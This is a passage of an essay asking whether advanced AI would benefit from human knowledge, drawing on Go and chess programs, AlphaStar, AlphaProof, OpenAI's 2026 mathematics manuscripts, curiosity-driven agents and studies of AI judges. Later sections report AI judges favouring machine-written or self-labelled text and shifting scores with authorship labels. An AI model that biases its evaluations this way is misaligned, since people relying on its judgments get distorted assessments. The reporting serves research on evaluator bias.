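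Considering longer tasks resolves part of the dispute. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of getting the whole proof right is about one in 10³⁰, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it will complete the proof 37% of the time, even though it has learned no step it couldn't already do. It matters little that the base model could in principle have written the proof, since, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually find a correct answer. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a system well beyond what people have written down, even if it mostly makes skills learned from human text more reliable.

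### The mathematics of 2026

Open research problems test this limit better than competition problems because a model can't have read a published answer, as long as the problems really are open. In 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions in existing papers, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

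A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them written largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question in operator algebras open since the 1940s.

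Checking has been slower, with about 42% of the main results formally proved in Lean by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

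Outside confirmation of individual manuscripts is still hard to find. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings when they came out. Even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. One claim, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, has some indirect support because it follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in Lean in November. The claim is therefore true if their proof is sound, although OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

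If even a modest share of the formally checked results settled open problems, then training on human text did not confine the model to conclusions that people had already reached. The results are much weaker evidence on whether the model could have reached them without human methods. Outsiders can't trace whose work it drew on, because OpenAI has not named the model or published the prompts. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas for the solution to a Navier–Stokes problem that it announced in September, which OpenAI denies.

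Some of the manuscripts have also added less to human knowledge than their number suggests. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of its writer who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Mathematicians often get more from the techniques in a proof than from its conclusion, and they can't use techniques they can't follow. A superintelligence, however, might have no difficulty reading such a paper, or might not need it to be readable.

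### Fields without a proof checker

Success in mathematics may not carry over to fields without an equivalent of a proof checker, which helps a system both while it is learning and afterwards. Suppose a system finds the right answer to a question once in 256 attempts. With a proof checker, it can discard the other 255, so one success is enough to solve the problem. If the question is why the Western Roman Empire fell, the system has 256 essays and no reliable way to pick out the best. A majority vote would not help, since the right answer is in the minority.

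Training also requires checking a great many answers. Yue and colleagues' training run used 128 problems at each step and eight attempts at each problem, so its 450 steps required checking about 460,000 answers. A computer can easily compare that many answers with a list of solutions, but nobody could run 460,000 clinical trials, and historians can't repeat past events to test their explanations.

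Many fields are somewhere in between. A system can check a weather forecast the next day, and an engineer can test a bridge design in a simulator that captures most of what matters. Villalobos and colleagues observed that synthetic data had shown much promise where outputs are easy to verify, but that it was unclear whether this would extend to other kinds of text. They also thought AI systems would probably need to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it. A system can use a checker to find out which of its own ideas are right, but not to get observations that neither it nor anyone else has made.

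Developers could use human records to check a system's answers in some of these fields. For example, a system could predict the outcomes of past clinical trials, and developers could compare its predictions with the recorded results without running new trials. The test would be fair only if the system had not already read those results. Training a model on every available medical paper would leave developers without their best test material, so it might be wise to hold some papers back.

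## What human knowledge adds to systems that teach themselves

In Go, researchers can test what human knowledge adds by training one program on human games and another without them, then having the two play each other. Each game produces an undisputed winner in minutes. Nobody can run the same comparison for medicine, because a clinical trial can take years to show whether a prediction was right.

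### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved through self-play. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained without any human games.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. For any position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play a little further and uses the network to evaluate the position it reaches. Along the way, the simulation always takes the move *a* with the highest score:

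$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

*Q(a)* is the average evaluation of the lines that began with *a*, *P(a)* is the network's probability for *a*, and *N(a)* is the number of times the search has tried *a*. *N* is the number of simulations so far, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that seem plausible but that the search has hardly tried.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average of 0.30, and move B 4 times, with an average of 0.20. The network gave A a probability of 50% and B a probability of 10%. A's score is then about 0.36 and B's is 0.40, so the program tries B next, although A has the higher average so far. If B turns out well, its average rises and the search returns to it more often.

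After each game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of simulations each move received, and its estimates towards the actual result. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network has a somewhat stronger player to learn from. A better network then makes the search stronger.

In its first training run, the program started with random play and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play took some account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred new variations. But it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long zigzag chases that are among the first things people learn about Go.

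To measure the value of human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves in games from an online Go server. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was also stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, although that version had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero later played matches against that version and against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

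| Opponent | How the opponent learned | AlphaGo Zero's training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3 days | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 40 days, with a larger network | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human moves than a network trained on human play. In professional games, the human-trained network gave the highest probability to the move the professional chose 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win those games, with a lower average squared error (0.177 against 0.207). (A sentence in the manuscript gives the opposite result, but it conflicts with the manuscript's own table.) A superintelligence that had mastered a subject without human help might likewise have something to learn about the people who practise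 it.

The 100–0 result understates the value of the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on identical data and found that two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) attributes much of the improvement to a larger network and concludes that the victory does not by itself show the benefits and drawbacks of human data.

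The network that learned from the Go server had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but it learned only from amateur games and never played against itself. AlphaGo Master is a better test because it had the same kind of network and the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. Its defeat by AlphaGo Zero suggests that starting from human games gave it no lasting advantage. It is less clear whether those games did any harm, because AlphaGo Master also used features that programmers designed by hand, and differences in training could explain part of the gap.

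People have since learned from the programs. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) reported that Go players were studying AlphaGo's games for insights and unusual moves.

### What the programmers supplied

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The psychologist Gary Marcus thought such claims went too far. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that people had given the program a good deal of knowledge before it played its first game.

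The programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, including how to score a finished game. They chose a type of network that can recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appears on the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what a position means. They left this out of the chess version because it is false in chess. Most importantly for Marcus, they built in the tree search, so the program did not have to discover it. Most of the paper's 17 authors knew Go well, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

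Silver and colleagues had listed the rules, scoring, grid and symmetries in their paper, so the dispute is less about what people supplied than about what counts as human knowledge. They didn't list tree search as knowledge of Go because it is a general method, but Marcus thinks it is the kind of built-in structure that makes learning possible. The results support his view that search is important. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the first published version of AlphaGo.

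Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with a DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score, without being given any rules or a tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go, that it failed, and that the company never reported the failure. He offers no evidence for this, but he has good reason to doubt that the system would have worked, since Go rewards looking far ahead and most of those video games did not.

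Later work answered part of the objection. DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Nature* in 2020, learned its own model of how a game develops and used that model in its search instead of the rules. It played chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) about as well as AlphaZero or better, and also learned Atari games. People still designed the search and the network, and a simulator still supplied the legal moves and the result of each game. But in this case DeepMind took out more human knowledge and had the same success, which Marcus had thought unlikely.

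Marcus also complained that AlphaGo Zero was narrow. It might have needed retraining from scratch to play on a smaller board, and it could not answer simple questions such as whether there were more black stones than white. He thought its success showed only that the same methods might work for similar games, with two players, exact rules and no hidden information. That is a fair limit on what can be inferred from Go, and it applies even more strongly to Silver's hope that a system at Ineffable Intelligence will discover the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

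Even granting Marcus's criticism, a program can become superhuman at Go without any human advice about which moves are good. The program did need people who knew how to build a learner. Later systems based on it would have that knowledge in their design and would not have to read about it, though a superintelligence redesigning itself might have reason to study how people arrived at tree search and what they tried before it.

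### KataGo

The most informative tests of human input came from a much smaller project. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu developed while working at the trading firm Jane Street, also began with random play and learned from games against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which used DeepMind's method, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. KataGo trained on fewer than 30 graphics processors for 19 days, whereas ELF used 2,000 for about two weeks.

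Wu did give KataGo some knowledge of Go. Its network received information that it could have worked out from the stones, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder and which areas were completely safe. The original AlphaGo had similar features for ladders, and AlphaGo Zero dropped them, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). To measure the effect of this knowledge, Wu trained a version of KataGo without these features and without two small rules that stopped the program wasting moves at the end of a game. After about two days, this version was rated 1,168 and the full program 1,329, a gap at which the full program would win about 72% of games. The version without the features and rules took about 1.55 times as long to train to the same strength.

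KataGo gained slightly more from another idea that depends on knowing how Go works. Besides predicting the winner, the network had to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long. Wu suggests that they help because when a program loses after misjudging one corner, the final ownership of each point shows where it went wrong, so it learns more than it would from the result alone.

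Multiplying Wu's figures gives a speedup of about 2.6 times from the two sets of Go-specific improvements, and about 3.6 times from four general ones that might work for other problems. The figures are approximate and come from short training runs. They show that human knowledge saved a lot of computation, which mattered to someone with fewer than 30 processors, but they don't rule out that the program could have become as strong without it. A superintelligence with far more computing power might not care about the saving.

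Human games helped KataGo in a different way, by providing positions that it would rarely have reached through self-play. Self-play can miss a good move because of the formula that guides the search. If the network gives an untried move a probability of 0.1%, and *c* is again 1, the bonus for that move is still only 0.04 after 1,600 simulations. As long as another move scores higher than that, the search will never try the move, so self-play won't correct the network's estimate.

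AlphaGo Zero reduces this problem by adding random noise to the probabilities, so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise skip. But Wu noticed that a good move might look bad at the first evaluation, and that the search would then drop it too soon. He made KataGo give such moves a minimum number of simulations, which helped but did not remove every blind spot.

The developer's release notes for a later set of networks, *Experimental Neural Nets*, describe another remedy. Human games and other outside sources supplied between 5% and 10% of the data, either as starting positions or as "hints", positions in which the search had to look closely at a surprising move that might be good. According to the notes, some of these positions were very different from those the program would normally meet if it played every game from an empty board. The outside data influenced which positions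 and moves the program explored, but it still generated all its training games by playing against itself and learned from them which moves were good.

KataGo's new networks also had extra training on Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening named after a Chinese professional. The developer hoped this would help them understand it significantly better. So self-play had left KataGo weak in at least one opening that professionals knew well, although the release notes don't establish whether it had ever found the opening.

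The Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled a collection of Go problems in the 1700s, and some players call number 120 the most difficult Go problem in the world. In 2019 KataGo's developers trained a special network on it. They started self-play games from positions in earlier human solutions, but did not tell KataGo which moves people believed were best. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that they used these positions partly because they weren't sure a program could learn the problem at all. Huge fights and unusual shapes were known weaknesses of Go programs.

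KataGo found new moves that changed people's understanding of the problem, but it also made mistakes. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021)*, a website by human researchers who worked on the problem, reports that about half of one series of self-play games contained errors, and that giving the program more simulations did not reliably reduce them. Finding the errors was hard work. After those games became part of the training material, the network played "incomparably better". KataGo's own page, *Extra Networks*, credits later discoveries to both specially trained networks and extensive human analysis.

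Nobody trained a matching network without the researchers' help, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from their help and how much from further training. Still, people far weaker than the program at ordinary Go found its mistakes. They had spent years on one problem, while most of the program's experience came from games that looked nothing like it. People have also exploited blind spots in ordinary games. In 2023, a strong amateur beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that another program had found.

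### Stockfish

Chess programs learned from human experts long before they learned from human games. Programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, giving points for extra pieces, a safe king, well-placed pawns and many other things that strong players look for. This only worked for knowledge that players could put into words. Klein (2022) writes in *Neural Networks for Chess* that when Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder, asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves so that he could correct the fault, the player could only say that you just don't play like that.

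Stockfish, which Klein considered the strongest chess program in 2022, relied for years on a hand-written evaluation of positions. Version 12, released in September 2020, added a small neural network that could evaluate most positions better. The developers kept the old evaluation partly because they hoped it would lead to improvements in the network or the search. It did not, and they removed it from the code in July 2023. Version 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without it.

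Stockfish's developers said the old evaluation made up about a quarter of the program's code but no longer mattered much to its strength. The program used it only when one side was so far ahead that a fast evaluation was more useful than an accurate one. They estimated that removing it would lower the program's rating by about 2 Elo points, roughly the difference between winning 50% of games and 50.3%. They thought it was probably the best evaluation of its kind, but it was no longer worth maintaining.

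Stockfish's hand-written evaluation helped train the neural networks that replaced it. The first networks learned from the program's own scores for millions of positions, which depended on the old evaluation. Later networks learned largely from the games of Leela Chess Zero, a program that had taught itself chess in much the same way as AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers therefore used human judgments about chess to get started and dropped them when they had a better source. The program's search still includes many shortcuts that people invented, but programmers keep only those that pass tests over thousands of games.

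### AlphaStar

In the video game StarCraft II, players collect resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only the parts of the map near their own units. In 2019 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then played against many versions of itself, including some trained to find weaknesses in the others.

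AlphaStar kept using human data during this second stage. Training penalised the program for straying too far from what the imitator would have done, and sometimes rewarded it for following the order in which a human player had built structures and units. A version that DeepMind trained without any human data was far weaker than the full program, and also weaker than a version that had only imitated people and never practised.

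This is the opposite of the result in Go. DeepMind's explanation is that good strategies in StarCraft are hard to find by trial and error. At each step a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and a game takes thousands of steps. If a program that has learned to fight well with ground soldiers tries aircraft instead, it has to construct the right buildings, build the aircraft and learn to fly them. Until it can do all of this, it will lose more often than before. Random changes will almost never get it that far. Recorded games show the whole strategy, so a program can learn it by imitation and then start to improve it.

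AlphaStar also lacked the search that AlphaGo Zero mainly learned from. In Go, a program can search ahead from the actual position and find a somewhat better move almost every time. A StarCraft player doesn't know the actual position, because most of what the opponent is doing is hidden. Even if the player did know it, the number of possible actions would make a similar search very difficult.

DeepMind's test doesn't prove that StarCraft programs need human examples, since a longer training run or a better way to explore might have succeeded without them. A program called OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game that also has hidden information and a huge number of possible actions, without using recorded human games, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. But human knowledge of the game still guided the program, because its programmers gave it extra rewards for steps they knew helped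 in winning and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy.

### Proofs, old papers and enzymes

Formal proof is like a game in that its rules are exact and a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. But while even random play in Go produces a winner, random steps in mathematics almost never produce a proof of anything interesting.

DeepMind's 2025 *Nature* paper on AlphaProof shows how much people contributed to a system famous for teaching itself. AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 individual steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. After that, it began the trial and error that, according to Silver and Sutton, produced a hundred million proofs.

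People had also supplied the problems. DeepMind collected about a million of them in ordinary language, and another model translated these into about 80 million formal statements, often making several versions of the same problem. A Go program doesn't need a collection like this, because it plays against itself and its goal is fixed. A computer can generate endless true statements of arithmetic, but most are as uninteresting as 48,211 + 7 = 48,218. The collected problems gave AlphaProof examples of what people find worth proving.

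AlphaProof could partly make up for a shortage of problems by generating its own. When it got stuck on a hard problem, it practised on many variations before returning to it. It solved its hardest problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. The results do not show how good AlphaProof would have become if it had started with only the rules of logic and a proof checker.

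In October 2025, GPT-5 found proofs of Erdős problems in existing papers, which shows a different use for human work. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the best-known list of these problems, had not known about the proofs. He explained that "open" on his website meant only that he was unaware of a solution. One of the solutions GPT-5 found was about 20 years old.

The OpenAI employees' claim of a discovery was embarrassing, but GPT-5 had done something useful. It had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems, and until those papers were connected to the list, they were no help to anyone who looked the problems up there. Later models seem to have solved some open problems themselves, but even they have reason to look for an existing proof first.

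Biology poses a difficulty that games and proofs don't, because its facts aren't contained in any set of rules. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the group's findings may have been essential to the discovery, even if Claude contributed its own ideas.

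It is hard to tell from the outside how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to the Copenhagen group. Claude might have noticed something the group had missed, or it might mainly have put together what the group had told it. Either way, someone had to do the laboratory work. A model could suggest what an enzyme does from its similarity to known enzymes, but we know what those enzymes do from experiments, and testing the suggestion takes more experiments.

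### Exact rules and somewhere to start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that AlphaGo needs a huge amount of data, but self-play can generate it if the program has precise rules or a perfect model of the game. This helps explain why human advice about good moves became redundant in Go and chess, where a program could play millions of games and the rules settled every result. The enzyme research had no such rules, so self-play could not replace the experiments.

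But exact rules and easy simulation can't be the whole explanation, because StarCraft has both. DeepMind could run as many games as it was willing to pay for, and AlphaStar still did much better with human examples. KataGo also learned from human positions, in a game where self-play works extremely well. In both cases the program could easily have tested a good idea, but was unlikely to try it on its own. The same was probably true of AlphaProof before it had seen any proofs.

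Human knowledge therefore helped these systems in two ways, and one might remain much more useful than the other as systems improve. One was to suggest what to try. A superintelligence would probably be much better at exploring than KataGo, so it would need fewer such suggestions, at least for problems people have already studied. It might still have blind spots, which would be hard to notice if all its copies had learned in the same way. People's records would help find them because people learned differently. Records from other AI systems would help too, and KataGo's release notes mention outside data that was not human.

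Human knowledge also supplied facts that the system had no means of observing. Better exploration would not replace these facts, because a program could not derive the Copenhagen group's measurements by simulation without already knowing how the enzymes behave. A superintelligence without its own laboratory would have to get the measurements from the people who made them.

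## What existing AI systems show about curiosity, boredom and taste for human content

Game programs such as KataGo explore in order to win. Researchers have also built agents that earn a reward for exploring even when it helps with nothing else, which makes them curious in the functional sense. We know why these agents explore because a programmer wrote the formula that drives them. Language models behave in far more varied ways, but the causes of their behaviour are much harder to identify.

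### Agents that seek surprise

A common design rewards an agent for events that it predicted badly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced a version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) scaled up in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. At each moment of a video game, the agent sees a picture and chooses an action. One neural network predicts what the next picture will contain. Another condenses the actual next picture into a list of numbers, called features. The reward is the squared difference between the predicted features and the actual ones:

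$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here *x_t* is the picture at time *t*, *a_t* is the action, *f* is the prediction, and *φ* is the network that extracts the features. Training then corrects the prediction, so the same event produces a smaller reward next time.

Suppose there are only two features, and the agent opens a door for the first time. It predicts 0.2 and 0.5, but the features turn out to be 0.8 and 0.1. The errors are 0.6 and 0.4, so the reward is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. After a few more openings it predicts 0.7 and 0.1, and the reward falls to 0.01, so the agent does better to look elsewhere.

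Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents never saw a score during training, and the researchers used scores only to check how well the agents played. The better of the two main versions outscored a player choosing moves at random in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., the agent in the largest training run discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

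The agents also learned to stay alive, although there was no explicit penalty for dying. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that a game was over because it could have revealed the aim. But dying sent an agent back to the start, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so death was boring in the functional sense and the agent learned to avoid it.

Curiosity produced good scores partly because people had designed the games. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns points and also makes the pattern of bricks more complicated. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange their games to keep leading players to something new. In games where the score had little to do with novelty, a curious agent sometimes did worse than a random one. The results give Musk's argument a little support, since things that people made held the attention of machines that had no information about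 people, although a much duller object could also hold their attention.

### The noisy television

One maze had nine rooms, with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently.

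Suppose that pressing the button sets one feature to 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent earns 0.25 for each press however long it has been watching, whereas the door from the earlier example soon earns it only 0.01. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the fault in terms of the value of information. The reward uses prediction error as a sign that there is something worth learning, but the television produces a large error without teaching the agent anything.

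The 2017 design had a partial defence: it predicted only changes that the agent might cause or that might affect it, so it could ignore clouds passing in the background. But an agent with a remote control causes the changes on the screen, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this was enough to make the defence fail.

That paper's remedy is to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable and reward only the rest. The television's error of 0.25 is all unavoidable, so watching it earns no reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds on Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in prediction, which also stops rewarding noise. A third method, random network distillation, feeds the current image to a network with fixed random settings and rewards the agent for failing to predict the output. The same image always gives the same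 output, so the agent soon learns to predict the outputs for a television with a few channels, and the reward runs out. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that a screen showing endless new images could still trap an agent that ignored the simpler television.

A superintelligence would presumably not waste time on white noise, but if it were rewarded for improvement, Yudkowsky's devices with hidden seeds could distract it in much the same way. These experiments show that engineers can build working curiosity into an agent, but not whether a system would develop curiosity unprompted or keep it if it could redesign itself.

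### Borrowing the human sense of interest

An agent that has learned to collect a piece of wood could go on to collect two pieces, then three, then four. It might improve at each task, so rewarding improvement would encourage all of them, but most people would find the series tedious. In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune argue that researchers have no way to measure this difference. They instead use a language model, which can identify the tasks people would find interestingly new, given what the agent can already do, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

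A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has language models invent the tasks and write the code for the simulated worlds where the agent attempts them. The model gets a few earlier tasks as inspiration. For each new task, the system finds the most similar ones in its archive, and a language model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. If so, the task can serve as a basis for later ones. The developers compare this check to the way researchers search the literature before they publish an idea.

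Some existing AI systems use human writing as a guide to what is worth trying. That guidance may be valuable even to a system that has no use for the facts in the writing.

OMNI provides less evidence about whether language models are interested in anything themselves. A model can correctly predict what people find interesting without sharing that interest, just as the editor of a fishing magazine can choose articles that anglers will love without wanting to fish.

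### A preference for machine-written text

If language models had tastes of their own, those tastes might show in the texts they choose. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave five models pairs of texts about the same thing, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. The texts described 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to recommend one product, paper or film. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice for pairs with a machine version by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, two of the five models, without knowing who had written which text.

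| Subject | Model that wrote the text | People chose the model's version | Models chose the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues treat people's preference for the machine versions as an upper limit on how much better those versions were, and count any stronger preference from the models as bias. On that assumption, the bias is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films.

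The assumption is questionable. Only about six people judged each kind of text, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. The models also wrote their film summaries from just the title and year, so the human and AI summaries could differ in content as well as style. The human texts weren't a weak comparison, though. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues point out in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that scientists work hard on their abstracts.

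Human taste also varies with training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment in which 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts that language models had produced from a prompt. The trained readers preferred the human writing, with odds of at least six to one. The other readers chose the machine excerpts as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. So some people prefer machine prose too, and Laurito and colleagues might have found a different baseline with a different group of assistants.

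The judges do not seem to have favoured their own work. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to see whether each model preferred its own writing to that of the other four. After he allowed for how popular each writer was and how often each judge chose machine text in general, models chose their own versions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. To test whether this could be chance, he shuffled which judge counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 gave a difference at least as large. By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, which he says readers should bear in mind, but his counts come from public data.

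He also found that many of the choices depended more on the order of the texts than on their content. In 27 runs where the data recorded which text came first, order alone decided a median of 40% of the pairs. In one run, a model chose the second text nine times out of ten. Calling these choices "taste" overstates them, since they often reverse when the two texts are swapped. But because the judges saw every pair in both orders, favoring one position would mostly hide a preference rather than create one.

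### Taste, familiarity or style

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, observed that the judges in the experiment were not told who had written each text. The bias may therefore have had little to do with recognising a machine author. Machine prose might be easier to predict, and models might favour predictable text whoever wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that model judges gave higher scores to texts with low perplexity, meaning texts that were easy for the model to predict.

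Familiarity does not fully explain why AI judges favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the texts that each judge found most predictable. The judges' preference for their own output had a ratio of only 1.03 on medical questions, where 1 would mean no preference, but 1.48 on programming tasks. There, the preference was strongest for texts that a judge recognised as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own work, or someone else's, changed its score. The words were identical, so their predictability can't have caused the change.

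The preference for machine-written text can reverse when judges see authorship labels. The French writer Raymond Queneau retold a trivial incident on a bus in 99 different styles. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) paired passages from 30 of these styles with versions by GPT-4 and asked people and models to choose between them, sometimes with the authorship labels swapped. Both favoured whichever passage had the human label, and the effect was about two and a half times as strong among the models. In November 2026, *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) likewise reported that model judges gave lower scores to texts bearing a language model's name than to those bearing a person's, though the size and direction of particular effects depended on the text.

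So a model can prefer machine prose when it isn't told who wrote it, yet prefer prose labelled as human. The second preference probably echoes human opinion, since people often write that they value art because a person made it. Neither preference looks much like a settled attitude to humanity. People also aren't neutral judges. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a health study, found that the odds of human evaluators giving an answer a higher rating were 2.65 times as high when another person had written it. For GPT-5 rating answers from its own family of models, the factor was 1.23. MedGemma, a medical model, rated its own family's answers lower.

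The best evidence on the origin of such preferences comes from studies of search systems. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that search systems based on neural networks tend to rank machine text above human text with the same meaning, whereas older systems that match words vary in which they rank higher. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), Huang, Bi and colleagues tested 13 neural search systems on 14 collections. Those trained mainly on examples of relevant passages ranked machine text higher in nearly every case. Others showed no consistent preference.

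Huang and colleagues then gave this training to three systems that had not had it. They scored the top five results on a scale from 1 (all written by people) to −1 (all written by machines). On one large collection of web searches, SimCSE's score fell from 0.38 to −0.05. The other two systems also moved towards machine text. This seems to be because the passages marked as relevant in the training data were more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest. Machine text has the same qualities, so a system that learned to use them as a shortcut for relevance would favour it. Fluency alone was only very weakly linked to the rankings, but in the systems' internal representations, machine text differed from human text in largely the same way that relevant passages differed from irrelevant ones.

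Search systems differ from chatbots, and the same cause may not explain GPT-4's choices. But in this case a bias against human writing came from training examples of what was relevant, without anything that could be called taste. The bias partly disappeared when Huang and colleagues changed those examples. A superintelligence might have no such bias, or a different one.

Even a strong dislike of human prose would be weak evidence about whether human knowledge was worth having. The AI judges in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between two presentations of the same thing. A system that disliked Pliny's style could rewrite his letters and keep his observations.

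### Left without a task

Researchers can let models choose a subject instead of asking them to choose between texts. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time, three times each. Szeider's instructions were that the model had no task and could "do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model ended each cycle by writing a note to itself that became the starting point for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

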